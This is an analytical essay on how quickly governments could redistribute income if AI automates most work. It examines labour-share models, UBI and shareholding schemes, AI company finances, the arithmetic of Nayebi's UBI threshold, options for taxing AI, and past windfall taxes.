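# How Plausible Is Rapid Redistribution After Transformative AI?

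## What rapid redistribution would require

Most working-age households live mainly on wages, and governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) did most paid work, the income that now goes to workers would go instead to the owners of AI companies, chips and robots. Redistribution means collecting income or wealth after people have earned it, usually through taxes, and passing it to others. Many hopeful accounts of an AI-driven economy assume that governments or companies would do this within months or a few years. Redistribution would take several steps, each with its own delays, and the assumption also depends on a claim about how the economy would change.

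### Transformative AI and the labour share

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. As a more checkable test, he said AI would qualify, for example, if it could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of hiring people. His definition also covers AI that changes the world on that scale through scientific discovery or surveillance while leaving most jobs alone. Jobs matter most for questions about income, so here the term means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

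Economists measure what is at stake with the labour share, the part of total income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners. *A new low for American workers* (Popular Information, 2026) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics measure of the labour share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Other measures are higher. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, puts today's share at 60%.

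Workers' pay need not fall when labour's share of income does. In the most extreme of the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues model, the labour share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, but the economy is also 32% larger than it would have been without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive the entire gain. The combined wages of office, professional and managerial workers fall 31% below their path without AI, while other workers' wages rise. In the model from *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), by contrast, further automation raises the average wage while lowering the labour share, provided that share is above a certain level.

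So the share can fall a long way before workers as a group are poorer. What would push it to zero is a separate matter, and Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, work through it with one formula:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is everything the economy produces. K is physical capital, which includes buildings, machines, chips and robots. H is human thinking, and AI is software that can do some of the same thinking. The inner function, G, combines H and AI into instructions, and the outer function, F, combines those instructions with the machines that carry them out. Machines and instructions are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, so whichever is scarce earns the larger reward.

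Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so accumulating hammers makes them cheap and hands valuable. They argue that this is why capital has not taken all income in the past, and that the capital share in rich countries has historically moved between 20% and 40%. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that capital has not substituted easily for labour in the US economy.

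Growiec and colleagues then vary what happens inside G. In their first case, AI remains a tool, and people and software complement each other. Software becomes abundant while human thinking remains scarce. Labour keeps a stable share of income, and the share going to AI software rises at first, then shrinks towards zero.

With partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone but cannot do others. Workers move into the tasks AI cannot do, and the price of those tasks rises because the economy still needs them. Output grows much more than with tool AI, and the owners of AI may profit greatly for a long time, but labour's share of income again ends up well above zero.

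Once AI can replace people in every essential task, human thinking stops being scarce and labour's share of income falls toward zero. Software's share also falls toward zero, because software can be copied onto whatever hardware exists. Chips and robots then become the bottleneck, and their owners' share approaches 100%. Income from AI software may rise sharply for a while before that happens.

Growiec and colleagues attach no dates to these end points. They also leave out how markets work and what people like to buy, and the second omission matters a lot. If customers insisted on human teachers, nurses or musicians and kept shifting their spending towards them, the economy would stay in the partial case however capable the machines became. Trammell and Patel answer that full automation requires only that each job have a machine-made alternative which buyers treat as fairly close, even if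 people still do some jobs. That is a guess about future tastes, and they acknowledge that the point needs fuller treatment. They also note that wages could be very high in absolute terms even when labour's share is tiny.

Trouble could start well before the end point. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour still takes 45% of income in 2030, yet 11.9% of all workers are unemployed, compared with a peak of just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis.

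### Who owns the capital

A rising capital share would matter less if everyone owned similar amounts of capital. Economists summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues, taking their figures from Trammell and Patel, put the US Gini at about 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. No direct estimate of the last figure seems to exist, so Trammell and Patel inferred it from the shares of public stock owned by the richest 1% of households (54%) and the poorest half (1%).

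If everyone held the same mix of assets, they reason, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100%. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They expect the actual outcome to be worse than 0.75, because poorer Americans hold most of their wealth in their homes, which would not help run an automated economy. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

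### Ways of sharing the income

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals by how much control each gives ordinary people over the capital itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that could take over most work. The proposals are listed below from least control to most.

| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
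|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | The owners |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Regular cash, without conditions | Private owners, under taxes and laws that voters can influence |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends, or public services that the fund's returns pay for | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Income-earning assets, such as shares | Citizens, as shareholders |

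Under universal basic services, the state would provide essentials such as housing and food for free, rather than the cash people would get under UBI. This need not change who owns anything. Trammell and Ho describe a deliberately extreme variant of UBC in which each citizen also holds a switch that can turn off some piece of equipment, much as a striking worker withdraws labour.

Control matters because a state that pays a UBI has to tax companies wherever they operate, and companies can move. A state or citizen who owns shares collects dividends wherever the company goes. Trammell and Ho take seriously the reply that people who want this security could buy shares with their UBI. The case for handing out capital directly then rests on other grounds: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may harm everyone else by giving a few people too much political power, and a large fund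 can make investments that small savers cannot.

Growiec and colleagues add that a shareholding grows with the capital stock, whereas a UBI of a fixed sum becomes negligible in a fast-growing economy unless the law ties it to something that grows. Capital owners would have reason to lobby against such a link. UBC, however, must prevent people from selling their stakes, or ownership would soon concentrate again.

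It remains unclear which scheme could start soonest. A UBI needs revenue and a list of recipients. UBC needs companies or their owners to give up shares, or a government to buy them, and the shares must then produce income.

### Acting before or after

Predistribution spreads ownership or opportunity before markets set incomes, so that those incomes are less unequal, whereas redistribution acts afterward. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue for predistribution in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*. Their main criticism is of the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. They argue that such a promise takes effect only once a company is extraordinarily rich, when it may have enough power to evade or overturn the promise. They would prefer wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, and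 AI tools that extend what workers can do.

They accept that redistribution may still be necessary, and that some forms of predistribution could slow growth for a time. UBC can be predistribution, if a government hands out shares in AI companies before those companies become hugely valuable, or redistribution, if it takes shares from the owners after the jobs have gone.

Acting early is difficult because voters and legislators must rely on a forecast. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, which is equally consistent with a future of small changes and with the early stage of a very large one.

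### Five steps from profit to payment

Whatever its form, a scheme has to complete a chain of five steps before and after anyone receives money.

1. The money exists. AI must raise somebody's income by enough to make up for lost wages.
2. Somebody collects it. A country whose AI and robots belong to foreigners may see much of the income leave before its tax office can act.
3. A law or contract obliges payment. Without one, recipients depend on goodwill.
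4. The payment arrives. The payer needs to know who the recipients are and have a way to reach them.
5. The scheme survives, through changes of government and, perhaps hardest, through a period when the recipients' labour is worth little.

AI could generate enough income to compensate workers without governments redistributing it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy gains almost three times what office and professional workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of national income would keep those workers at the income they would have had without AI. That is roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and old-age health programmes. But no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to new technology. Korinek and colleagues point to the American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports, where compensation mostly did not come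 on its own.

### Three lags and a deadline

The standard way to think about slow government action comes from the economist Milton Friedman. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), he argued that governments should steady the economy through fixed rules instead of case-by-case decisions. He divided the delay in any response to a disturbance into three parts: the time it takes to recognise the need for action, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects on the economy.

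Friedman argued that with fixed rules, recognizing the need to act takes no time. Unemployment insurance already works this way, since spending rises when more people claim, without another vote. Good administration can also cut the wait between recognition and action to almost nothing. A new decision is slower at both stages. Even when the details of a tax change are ready in advance, officials have to inform taxpayers, employers have to adjust their procedures, and forms have to be printed.

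Redistribution after job losses requires slightly different definitions of Friedman's three lags. Here, the recognition lag is the time to notice that the losses are large and likely to last, the decision lag is the time to pass a law, and the implementation lag is the time from the law to the first payment. Friedman included administrative work in his second lag, and his third measured how long spending takes to revive the economy. The last lag ends at the first payment here because workers who have lost their wages are waiting for that money.

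Recognising when to act may be harder with AI than in an ordinary recession. The three scenarios in the Korinek paper begin from the same current data, and nearly all the divergence between them comes after 2027. An automatic trigger, which starts payments when a statistic crosses a threshold, would remove the need to judge the moment, but somebody must still choose the statistic. The labour share may be a poor choice, though it looks like the natural one. Fortune (2026) reported that it hit a record low of 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, so a trigger set at the previous record would have started payments while AI's effect on jobs was still hard to see.

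Rapid redistribution means that the first payments reach people within about two years of large job losses. Because the two years start with the losses, part of the decision and implementation lags can fall before them if a law is already on the books or a fund already holds assets.

Growiec and colleagues write that no country has permanently adopted a UBI, but the Marshall Islands began a national one on 26 November 2025, with a first quarterly payment of $201.92 to every citizen living there. According to *Marshall Islands abuzz over 'UBI'* (Johnson, 2025), the programme took two years to prepare. The money was already in a trust fund that the United States had paid for, and the social security agency had only about 33,000 people to enrol, yet officials still handed out many of the first cheques at tables in the national gymnasium. The payments come to about $800 a year, so a government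 can start a UBI in about two years and still replace very little of a lost wage.

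## How much money AI profits could supply

Advocates of a UBI in the United States often propose $1,000 a month. Paying about 270 million adults $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is about $33 trillion, so this would be roughly a tenth of GDP.

That would not be enough for anyone to live on comfortably, since the federal poverty guideline for a person living alone was $15,650 in 2025. It also would not replace lost pay. Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That is about $16 trillion a year, five times the cost of the UBI.

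The $3.24 trillion is a gross figure. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax costs the government nothing, and a UBI could replace some existing benefits. The net cost would therefore be lower in today's economy, but the difference would shrink as AI takes over paid work, because fewer recipients would earn enough to pay the money back.

The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, so a UBI would take more than 60% of its revenue. It already spends more than it collects. The Congressional Budget Office put the deficit at $2 trillion for the first 11 months of fiscal 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Federal budget deficit reaches $2T in first 11 months*).

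Company profits are the other obvious source of funding. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) put the earnings of all US corporations at $4.42 trillion a year in the third quarter, up 23% in twelve months. Paying for a UBI would take 73% of that total, which includes the profits of grocers and oil companies as well as AI firms. Profits are also about twice their historic average share of GDP, according to *Corporate profits just hit roughly 13.5% of GDP, twice the historic average* (Tully, 2026).

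AI accounts for only part of the boom in profits. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303% in computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, but also 292% in chemicals, which are largely drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels.

### What AI companies earn now

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run advanced AI, earns the most from the AI boom. For the three months to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income (profit after all costs and taxes) of $65.3 billion. Four such quarters would produce about $261 billion in profit.

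Cloud companies rent out computing power and are among Nvidia's biggest customers. Nvidia's sales to the largest of them and similar firms came to $60.1 billion in the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together already made about $260 billion in profit in their financial years ending between December 2024 and June 2025, though much of that came from advertising, office software and online shopping.

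The companies that build the best-known AI models mostly lose money. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to more than $10.9 billion even though its revenue rose by about half (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

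| Source of money | Amount a year | Share of the UBI bill |
|---|---|---|
| All federal revenue, fiscal 2025 | $5.2 trillion | 160% |
| All US corporate earnings, third quarter of 2026 | $4.42 trillion | 136% |
| Federal corporate income tax, fiscal 2025 | $450 billion | 14% |
| Nvidia's net income, at its latest quarterly rate | $261 billion | 8% |
| Net income of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, 2024–25 | $260 billion | 8% |
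| Anthropic's operating result, at its latest quarterly rate | loss of $2 billion | none |
| OpenAI's operating result, at its latest quarterly rate | loss of $44 billion | none |

If the government had confiscated everything Nvidia and the three cloud companies earned, the money would have paid for about two months of a UBI.

Growth could change this quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $1.4 billion. If revenue kept growing at its latest pace, 47% a quarter, for another year, Anthropic would then be taking in about $320 billion a year. At the 15% margin Anthropic reported on its own adjusted measure, the profit would be about $48 billion, or 1.5% of the bill.

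### Valuation, profit and cash

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. That price valued its roughly 18 billion shares at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Investors bought only 980 million shares in the offering, for $81 billion. The other $1.4 trillion is an estimate of what the remaining shares would sell for at the same price.

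Profit is revenue minus costs over some period, so its size depends on which costs count. Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter on its adjusted measure, which leaves out pay in shares and charges for matching employees' donations to charity. With those costs included, it had an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because its rising valuation increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, and accounting rules required it to record that increase as a non-cash charge.

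A government could raise money from AI companies by taxing their profits, collecting dividends on shares it owns, or selling those shares. A tenth of Anthropic would be worth $150 billion at the offer price, enough for a single payment of about $555 to each adult. To raise that much, the government would have to sell nearly twice as many shares as Anthropic sold in its record offering, which would probably push the price down. If it kept the stake, it would depend on dividends from a company that is still losing money.

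Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks in its latest quarter. If it kept up that pace for a year, a tenth of the total would give each adult about $42. Even a public fund worth $7 trillion, paying out 4% a year, would supply only $280 billion, under a tenth of the cost of the UBI.

Valuations rise before profits do because investors pay today for earnings they expect over decades, while the company has to spend first. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. About $70 billion of that, slightly more than a year's revenue, falls due within 12 months, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI's total cash flow from 2026 through 2030 will be about minus $278 billion, according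 to internal projections that the Financial Times obtained and Blake (2026) summarised in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*.

US companies can also deduct past losses from later profits, within limits, which reduces their future tax. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron 2026), so the Treasury might collect little from it for some time after it becomes profitable. AI companies' profits may also never justify their valuations. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, called Anthropic's opening valuation too high, given how little anyone knows about the size of the market or how well the company can fend off rivals.

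### Who else could receive the gains

AI could make a country much richer without making AI companies very profitable, because customers would get part of the gain through lower prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) summarises an argument by the writer Dave Friedman, who estimates that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which companies meter AI use, falls roughly two-hundred-fold a year.

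Lower prices would make a $12,000 payment go further, but the state cannot collect the savings and redistribute them. People who spend the most benefit the most, and people who have lost their wages and received nothing in return cannot buy even cheap goods for long.

Some of the gain could go to businesses that use AI, such as an insurer that handles claims with far fewer staff. If its rivals do the same, competition would eventually turn those savings into lower prices too. Chip makers are doing better for now. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. Growiec and colleagues' case of full automation also favors hardware, with its owners taking nearly all income. But Nvidia's margin depends on rivals failing to make comparable chips.

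Landowners could also gain, because AI can produce more software and perhaps more robots but not more land in places where people want to live. If other goods became cheap and everyone received a monthly payment, landlords could raise rents and take part of that payment. Some owners in each of these groups live abroad, where the country whose workers lost their jobs could not easily tax them.

### Nayebi's threshold

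In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated how good AI would have to be before profits from it could pay for a UBI. He set the UBI at 11% of GDP, which is the same $12,000 per adult as a share of the smaller 2024 GDP. He made five main assumptions.

1. Machines do 42% of the tasks in the economy and people do the rest. That split never changes, and no new kinds of work appear.
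2. Tasks complement each other, so the slow ones hold back total output. The strength of this effect is a number, σ (sigma), which Nayebi set at 0.66. Below 1, tasks are hard to substitute for one another.
3. AI capability is a number, γ (gamma), which equals 1 for automation before AI. A higher γ gives automated tasks more weight in the economy.
4. Households save 22% of output, and the stock of capital settles at about 3.3 times a year's output.
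5. The public receives 14.5% of the income from capital, the midpoint of estimates of the effective US corporate tax rate, after operating costs have used up about half of that income.

The UBI is affordable once γ reaches a threshold, γ*. With some terms gathered together, his formula is:

γ* = [ (B/Y) ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × M) ]^σ

B/Y is the cost of the UBI as a share of GDP. Θ (theta) is the public's share of capital income, and c is the part that operating costs use up. M is the share of GDP that goes to capital when γ equals 1, and Nayebi's figures make it about 0.14. With his numbers the formula becomes:

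γ* = [ 0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.5 × 0.14) ]^0.66 ≈ 4.8

Nayebi gives the threshold as a range, 5 to 6 times the productivity of automation before AI, because higher operating costs raise it. AI would pass the threshold in about 2028 if its capability doubled every year from 2025, and in about 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

Raising the public share from today's 14.5% to a third cuts the threshold from about 5 to about 3, but increases beyond half lower it only slightly. If operating costs used up 75% of capital income instead of 50%, the threshold at today's public share would be about 8. Nayebi warns that heavier regulation or bureaucracy might raise costs in this way, so a government could lose part of what it gained by taking a larger share.

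Competition reduces profits, which raises the threshold for funding a UBI from them. In Nayebi's simulations, the threshold is lowest under a monopoly, rises steeply as the number of AI companies grows from one to about five, and hardly changes beyond ten. A monopoly therefore makes a UBI easier to fund, but it also charges higher prices to the people who receive it.

### An impossible share of GDP

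The headline result fails a simple check. If the public receives 14.5% of capital income and half of that goes on costs, it keeps 7.25% of capital income. For that to equal 11% of GDP, capital income would have to be about 152% of GDP, which is impossible because capital income is part of GDP.

Nayebi's formula lets capital's share exceed 100% of GDP because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed while γ rises. His case with a public share of one third is below that limit if costs stay at 50%, since capital income would then have to be 66% of GDP. With costs at 75%, it would have to be 132%, so the scheme fails. The headline case fails even with market power, because the public's 7.25% share of combined capital income and monopoly profits would still have to equal 11% of GDP.

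A deeper problem is how γ enters the model. Economists normally model better AI as making each machine produce more. When tasks complement each other, the machines' work then becomes abundant and cheap, and capital's share of income falls, as it does in the partial automation that Growiec and colleagues describe. Nayebi notes that the boost from AI would then shrink towards zero, and he increases the weight of automated tasks instead, which produces the threshold. With the usual treatment, capital's share would start at 14% and decline as AI improved, so no level of capability would be enough. In Nayebi's version, a higher γ reduces total output if the number of machines and workers stays the same.

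Nayebi says the UBI would need no additional taxes, but the 14.5% public share is a tax that the government already collects and spends, so a UBI would take that money from existing programmes. A larger public share and lower costs would still make a UBI easier to fund, but the 5-to-6 figure and the dates should not serve as forecasts.

### Taxes fall when wages do

A government paying for a UBI would also be losing revenue. Individual income taxes, most of them on wages, supplied about half of US federal revenue in fiscal 2025, and payroll taxes supplied another third. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, argue that revenue from labour taxes may shrink just when people most need redistribution. Korinek also worked on the Anthropic scenarios.

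*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* estimates that the tax on a worker is about a third of what the worker costs to employ. Suppose a company replaces someone who costs $90,000 a year with an AI service that costs $20,000. The government loses about $30,000 in tax. If the company keeps the whole $70,000 saving as profit and pays 14.5% tax on it, the government gets back about $10,000. That leaves the government $20,000 a year worse off before paying the former worker anything. If competition forces the company to pass the saving on to customers, there may be no extra profit to tax.

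How much a tax on AI profits could raise depends on how much the economy grows. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, capital owners' extra income is worth about a third of what GDP would have been without AI. A 14.5% tax on that income would raise a little under 5% of that GDP, about half the cost of a UBI, and a 30% tax would cover nearly all of it. A 30% rate is high, but the main US corporate tax rate was 35% until 2017. However, office and professional workers, who tend to pay higher tax rates, lose the most in that scenario, so tax revenue from wages would fall even though total wages would not.

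If nearly all wages disappeared, a UBI would be harder to fund because the government would also lose most of its payroll tax revenue, now about $1.75 trillion a year. Replacing payroll taxes and paying for a UBI would take about $5 trillion a year, or 15% of today's GDP, before counting any lost income tax. That would be possible only if the economy grew a great deal or if the owners of capital gave up a much larger share of their income than they do now.

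For the first of two stages in the transition, when labour's share of income falls but people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood favour relying more on consumption taxes. These taxes are especially useful while AI companies make losses, because they raise money whether or not the seller makes a profit. Growiec and colleagues add that a consumption tax reduces income inequality when the government pays the proceeds out as a UBI, although recipients would pay some of it back in tax when they shopped. The tax increases inequality when the government spends the proceeds on capital investment or subsidies for AI.

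Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the possible change to earlier ones, such as the creation of the welfare state in the late nineteenth century and the spread of value added taxes in the late twentieth. Governments made each change in response to a major economic shift, sometimes late.

The second stage begins when autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and also use a growing share of resources, for example by building more computers. Human consumption is then a shrinking part of the economy, and a tax on it may raise too little. Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on the AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Whatever the government leaves untaxed can grow and be taxed later, so the best rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. People who have just lost their wages have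 good reason to want the money now, but taxing more at the start leaves less to tax later.

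## Taxing AI profits

A government that wants a share of AI income has to decide what to tax, and each choice gives taxpayers a different way to avoid paying. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees on data centres to a surcharge on employers who replace workers. Most of the options that could raise large sums are versions of six taxes.

| Tax | What the government taxes | Who pays | How payers can avoid it |
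|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate income tax | Profit after deductions | Companies | Deduct investment and past losses, or book profits abroad |
| Excess-profits tax | Profit above a set normal level | Companies | Inflate costs, or inflate the normal level |
| Tax on capital income | Dividends, and gains on shares when owners sell | Shareholders | Keep the shares and borrow against them |
| Wealth tax | The value of what people own, sold or not | Very rich households | Move away, or undervalue private companies |
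| Compute or robot tax | Chips, data centres or robots | Their operators | Build elsewhere, or relabel the machine |
| Token tax | AI use, by volume or price | AI companies, and through them their customers | Run models in-house, or redefine the token |

### Company profits

The United States taxes corporate profits at 21%, but a company that makes no profit owes nothing. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. Profitable technology companies often pay far less than 21%. He cites recent effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, all well below the 14.5% in Nayebi's model.

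One reason is bonus depreciation, a rule that lets a company deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once instead of spreading it over the equipment's life. A company that buys more chips every year can keep postponing its taxes. The Treasury may collect much of this tax eventually, but it collects the least during a building boom, which could be when workers are losing their jobs.

An excess-profits tax leaves ordinary profits alone and takes a large part of the rest, so the law has to define "ordinary". A 1940 American law let companies use either 95% of their average earnings from 1936 to 1939 or a return of about 8% on invested capital. Neither test suits AI companies well. Several have only past losses to average, and under the invested-capital test a company with $500 billion of capital could earn $40 billion a year before it owed any excess-profits tax.

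Economists like the idea of taxing AI profits because a government can, in principle, tax rents (returns above what it takes to get someone to invest) without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, give monopoly profits in AI as an example and suggest taxing them through a corporate tax that exempts normal returns. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, agree that taxing a true windfall doesn't reduce the investment behind it, but they warn that such windfalls are hard to capture and that substantial revenue may be years away.

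Investors who expect a government to take most of AI companies' profits will pay less for the companies' shares, so those profits would not be a pure windfall.

### Capital income and wealth

Shareholders pay tax on dividends when they receive them and on capital gains when they sell their shares. Founders of AI companies receive few dividends and don't have to sell. They can live on loans secured by their shares, and when they die, a rule called step-up in basis erases the untaxed gain for their heirs.

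Gordon and Patel would rather fix these gaps than tax AI itself. They rely on a working paper by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner that projects US federal debt under several AI scenarios. Without AI, debt rises from 101% of GDP now to 175% in 2056. AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, and the reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to people at the top. This is surprising because most federal revenue comes from taxes on work, and it suggests that growth could outweigh the lost wage taxes. Taxing the same gains at ordinary income rates would bring debt below its current share of GDP. Still, a 49-point reduction over thirty years would pay for less than five years of a UBI that costs 10% of GDP a year.

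A wealth tax applies to shares even if their owners haven't sold them. Officials therefore have to value private companies, and owners have to find cash to pay the tax, which may mean selling part of the company. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed tax on AI companies would avoid the need for cash because it would be payable in shares. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to move capital abroad or misstate its value unless countries cooperate.

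### Machines and tokens

Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution, because taxing compute would slow the growth that has to pay for everything else. The think tank ITIF also opposes a compute tax in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026). Gordon and Patel raise a simpler objection to any special tax on AI. A tax heavy enough to slow AI would shrink its own base, so a tax that raises a lot of money is probably not slowing AI much.

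Officials would also have to define the unit they were taxing. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Electricity is easier to measure because utilities already meter it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But a meter cannot separate AI from other computing, and companies can move the work to wherever the rate is lowest.

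The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that governments auction permits to build chips and robots and pay out the proceeds as a citizen's dividend. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax combined with a UBI, and see an advantage in companies paying before they build, which gives them less chance to evade the tax. The government would have to closely monitor where anyone was building chips or robots.

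A token tax applies to the use of AI models. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour charging it at the point of sale, so that it depends on where customers use AI, not where the AI company is. Korinek and Lockwood would charge only final consumers, like a retail sales tax. They would exempt sales to businesses because taxing those too would add tax at each stage of production and discourage companies from using AI.

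Exempting employers from a token tax is hard to reconcile with the tax's purpose, because employers buy the AI that replaces workers. The tax would then fall largely on households' chatbot subscriptions, so it would work as a modest consumption tax and raise little from automation.

Measuring tokens is also awkward. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would tax AI use by the amount of data. Its unit of "computational processing" is 10 kilobytes of binary data, according to the tax columnist Leahey (2026). Ten kilobytes holds about 2,500 tokens of plain English text but only a small part of a photograph. A company generating video would therefore owe far more than one generating legal advice, regardless of their effects on jobs.

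### Why a token tax fades

Even a well-designed token tax may eventually raise very little revenue relative to total income. In Growiec and colleagues' model, software's share of income tends to zero in the long run, while full automation takes physical capital's share towards 100%.

If software earns 10% of national income, a 20% tax on those earnings raises 2% of national income. If software's share later falls to 1%, the same tax raises 0.2%. By contrast, a 20% tax on income from physical capital would raise 6% of national income when capital's share is 30% and 18% when it is 90%. The 18% would be enough to pay for a UBI of a tenth of GDP and replace today's payroll taxes.

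Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax that funds a UBI to reduce inequality more than a capital tax would in the short run, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. They also note that AI companies could make the token tax less effective by manipulating their prices, which they can do more easily than machine owners can manipulate rents.

The long-run result applies only to income from software. The price of a token also covers chips and electricity, so a tax on AI sales would reach some hardware income as long as customers kept buying AI by the token. The tax would not apply to a manufacturer that ran its own models on its own machines. A company with a lasting lead could also keep charging high prices for software that cost almost nothing to copy.

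### What an equal payment does to inequality

Growiec and colleagues also claim that a UBI not funded by a tax leaves inequality unchanged, because adding the same sum to every income does not change the variance, a measure of how widely incomes are spread. The dollar gaps between incomes do stay the same. But the paper defines inequality relative to the average income, which an equal payment raises, so inequality by that definition falls.

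Take two people with incomes of $20,000 and $80,000. The average is $50,000, and each of them is $30,000 away from it, or 60%. Give both $12,000. They now have $32,000 and $92,000, the average is $62,000, and each is still $30,000 away, which is only 48%. In general:

relative spread after = relative spread before × m ÷ (m + t)

Here m is the average income before the payment and t is the payment. The variance is the square of the spread, so in this example it falls by about 35%. The Gini coefficient shrinks by the same factor as the spread, from 0.30 to 0.24. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini would change slightly, but here it falls by a fifth. Their formula for the variance divides by average income including the payment, so it gives the same fall in variance.

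If the government printed the money and the economy produced no more than before, prices would rise and everyone's income would buy proportionally less. But the ratios between incomes would be the same as in the example, so relative inequality would still fall.

An equal payment therefore reduces relative inequality whichever tax funds it, unless the tax takes a larger share from the poor. The token tax is still a weak way to fund a UBI, because its revenue would shrink over time, and the payments would shrink with it.

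### How quickly windfall taxes have raised money

Governments have often taxed sudden profits, and most of them collected the first money within about a year of announcing the tax.

| Tax | Announced | Became law | First money | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British excess profits duty | September 1915 | December 1915 | 1916 | £285 million in 1918–19, about 5% of GDP |
| US excess-profits tax | July 1940 | October 1940 | March 1941 | About $11 billion in fiscal 1945, about 5% of GDP |
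| US crude oil tax | April 1979 | April 1980 | 1980 | $80 billion gross, against a forecast of $393 billion |
| British utilities tax | July 1997 | July 1997 | December 1997 | £5.2 billion, as planned |
| British energy levy | May 2022 | July 2022 | By March 2023 | Under £3 billion in the first financial year; the Treasury had expected about £5 billion in twelve months |
| EU energy contribution | September 2022 | October 2022 | 2023 | The European Commission expected about €25 billion |
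| Italian bank tax | August 2023 | October 2023 | None of note | Almost nothing, against hopes of €2–3 billion |

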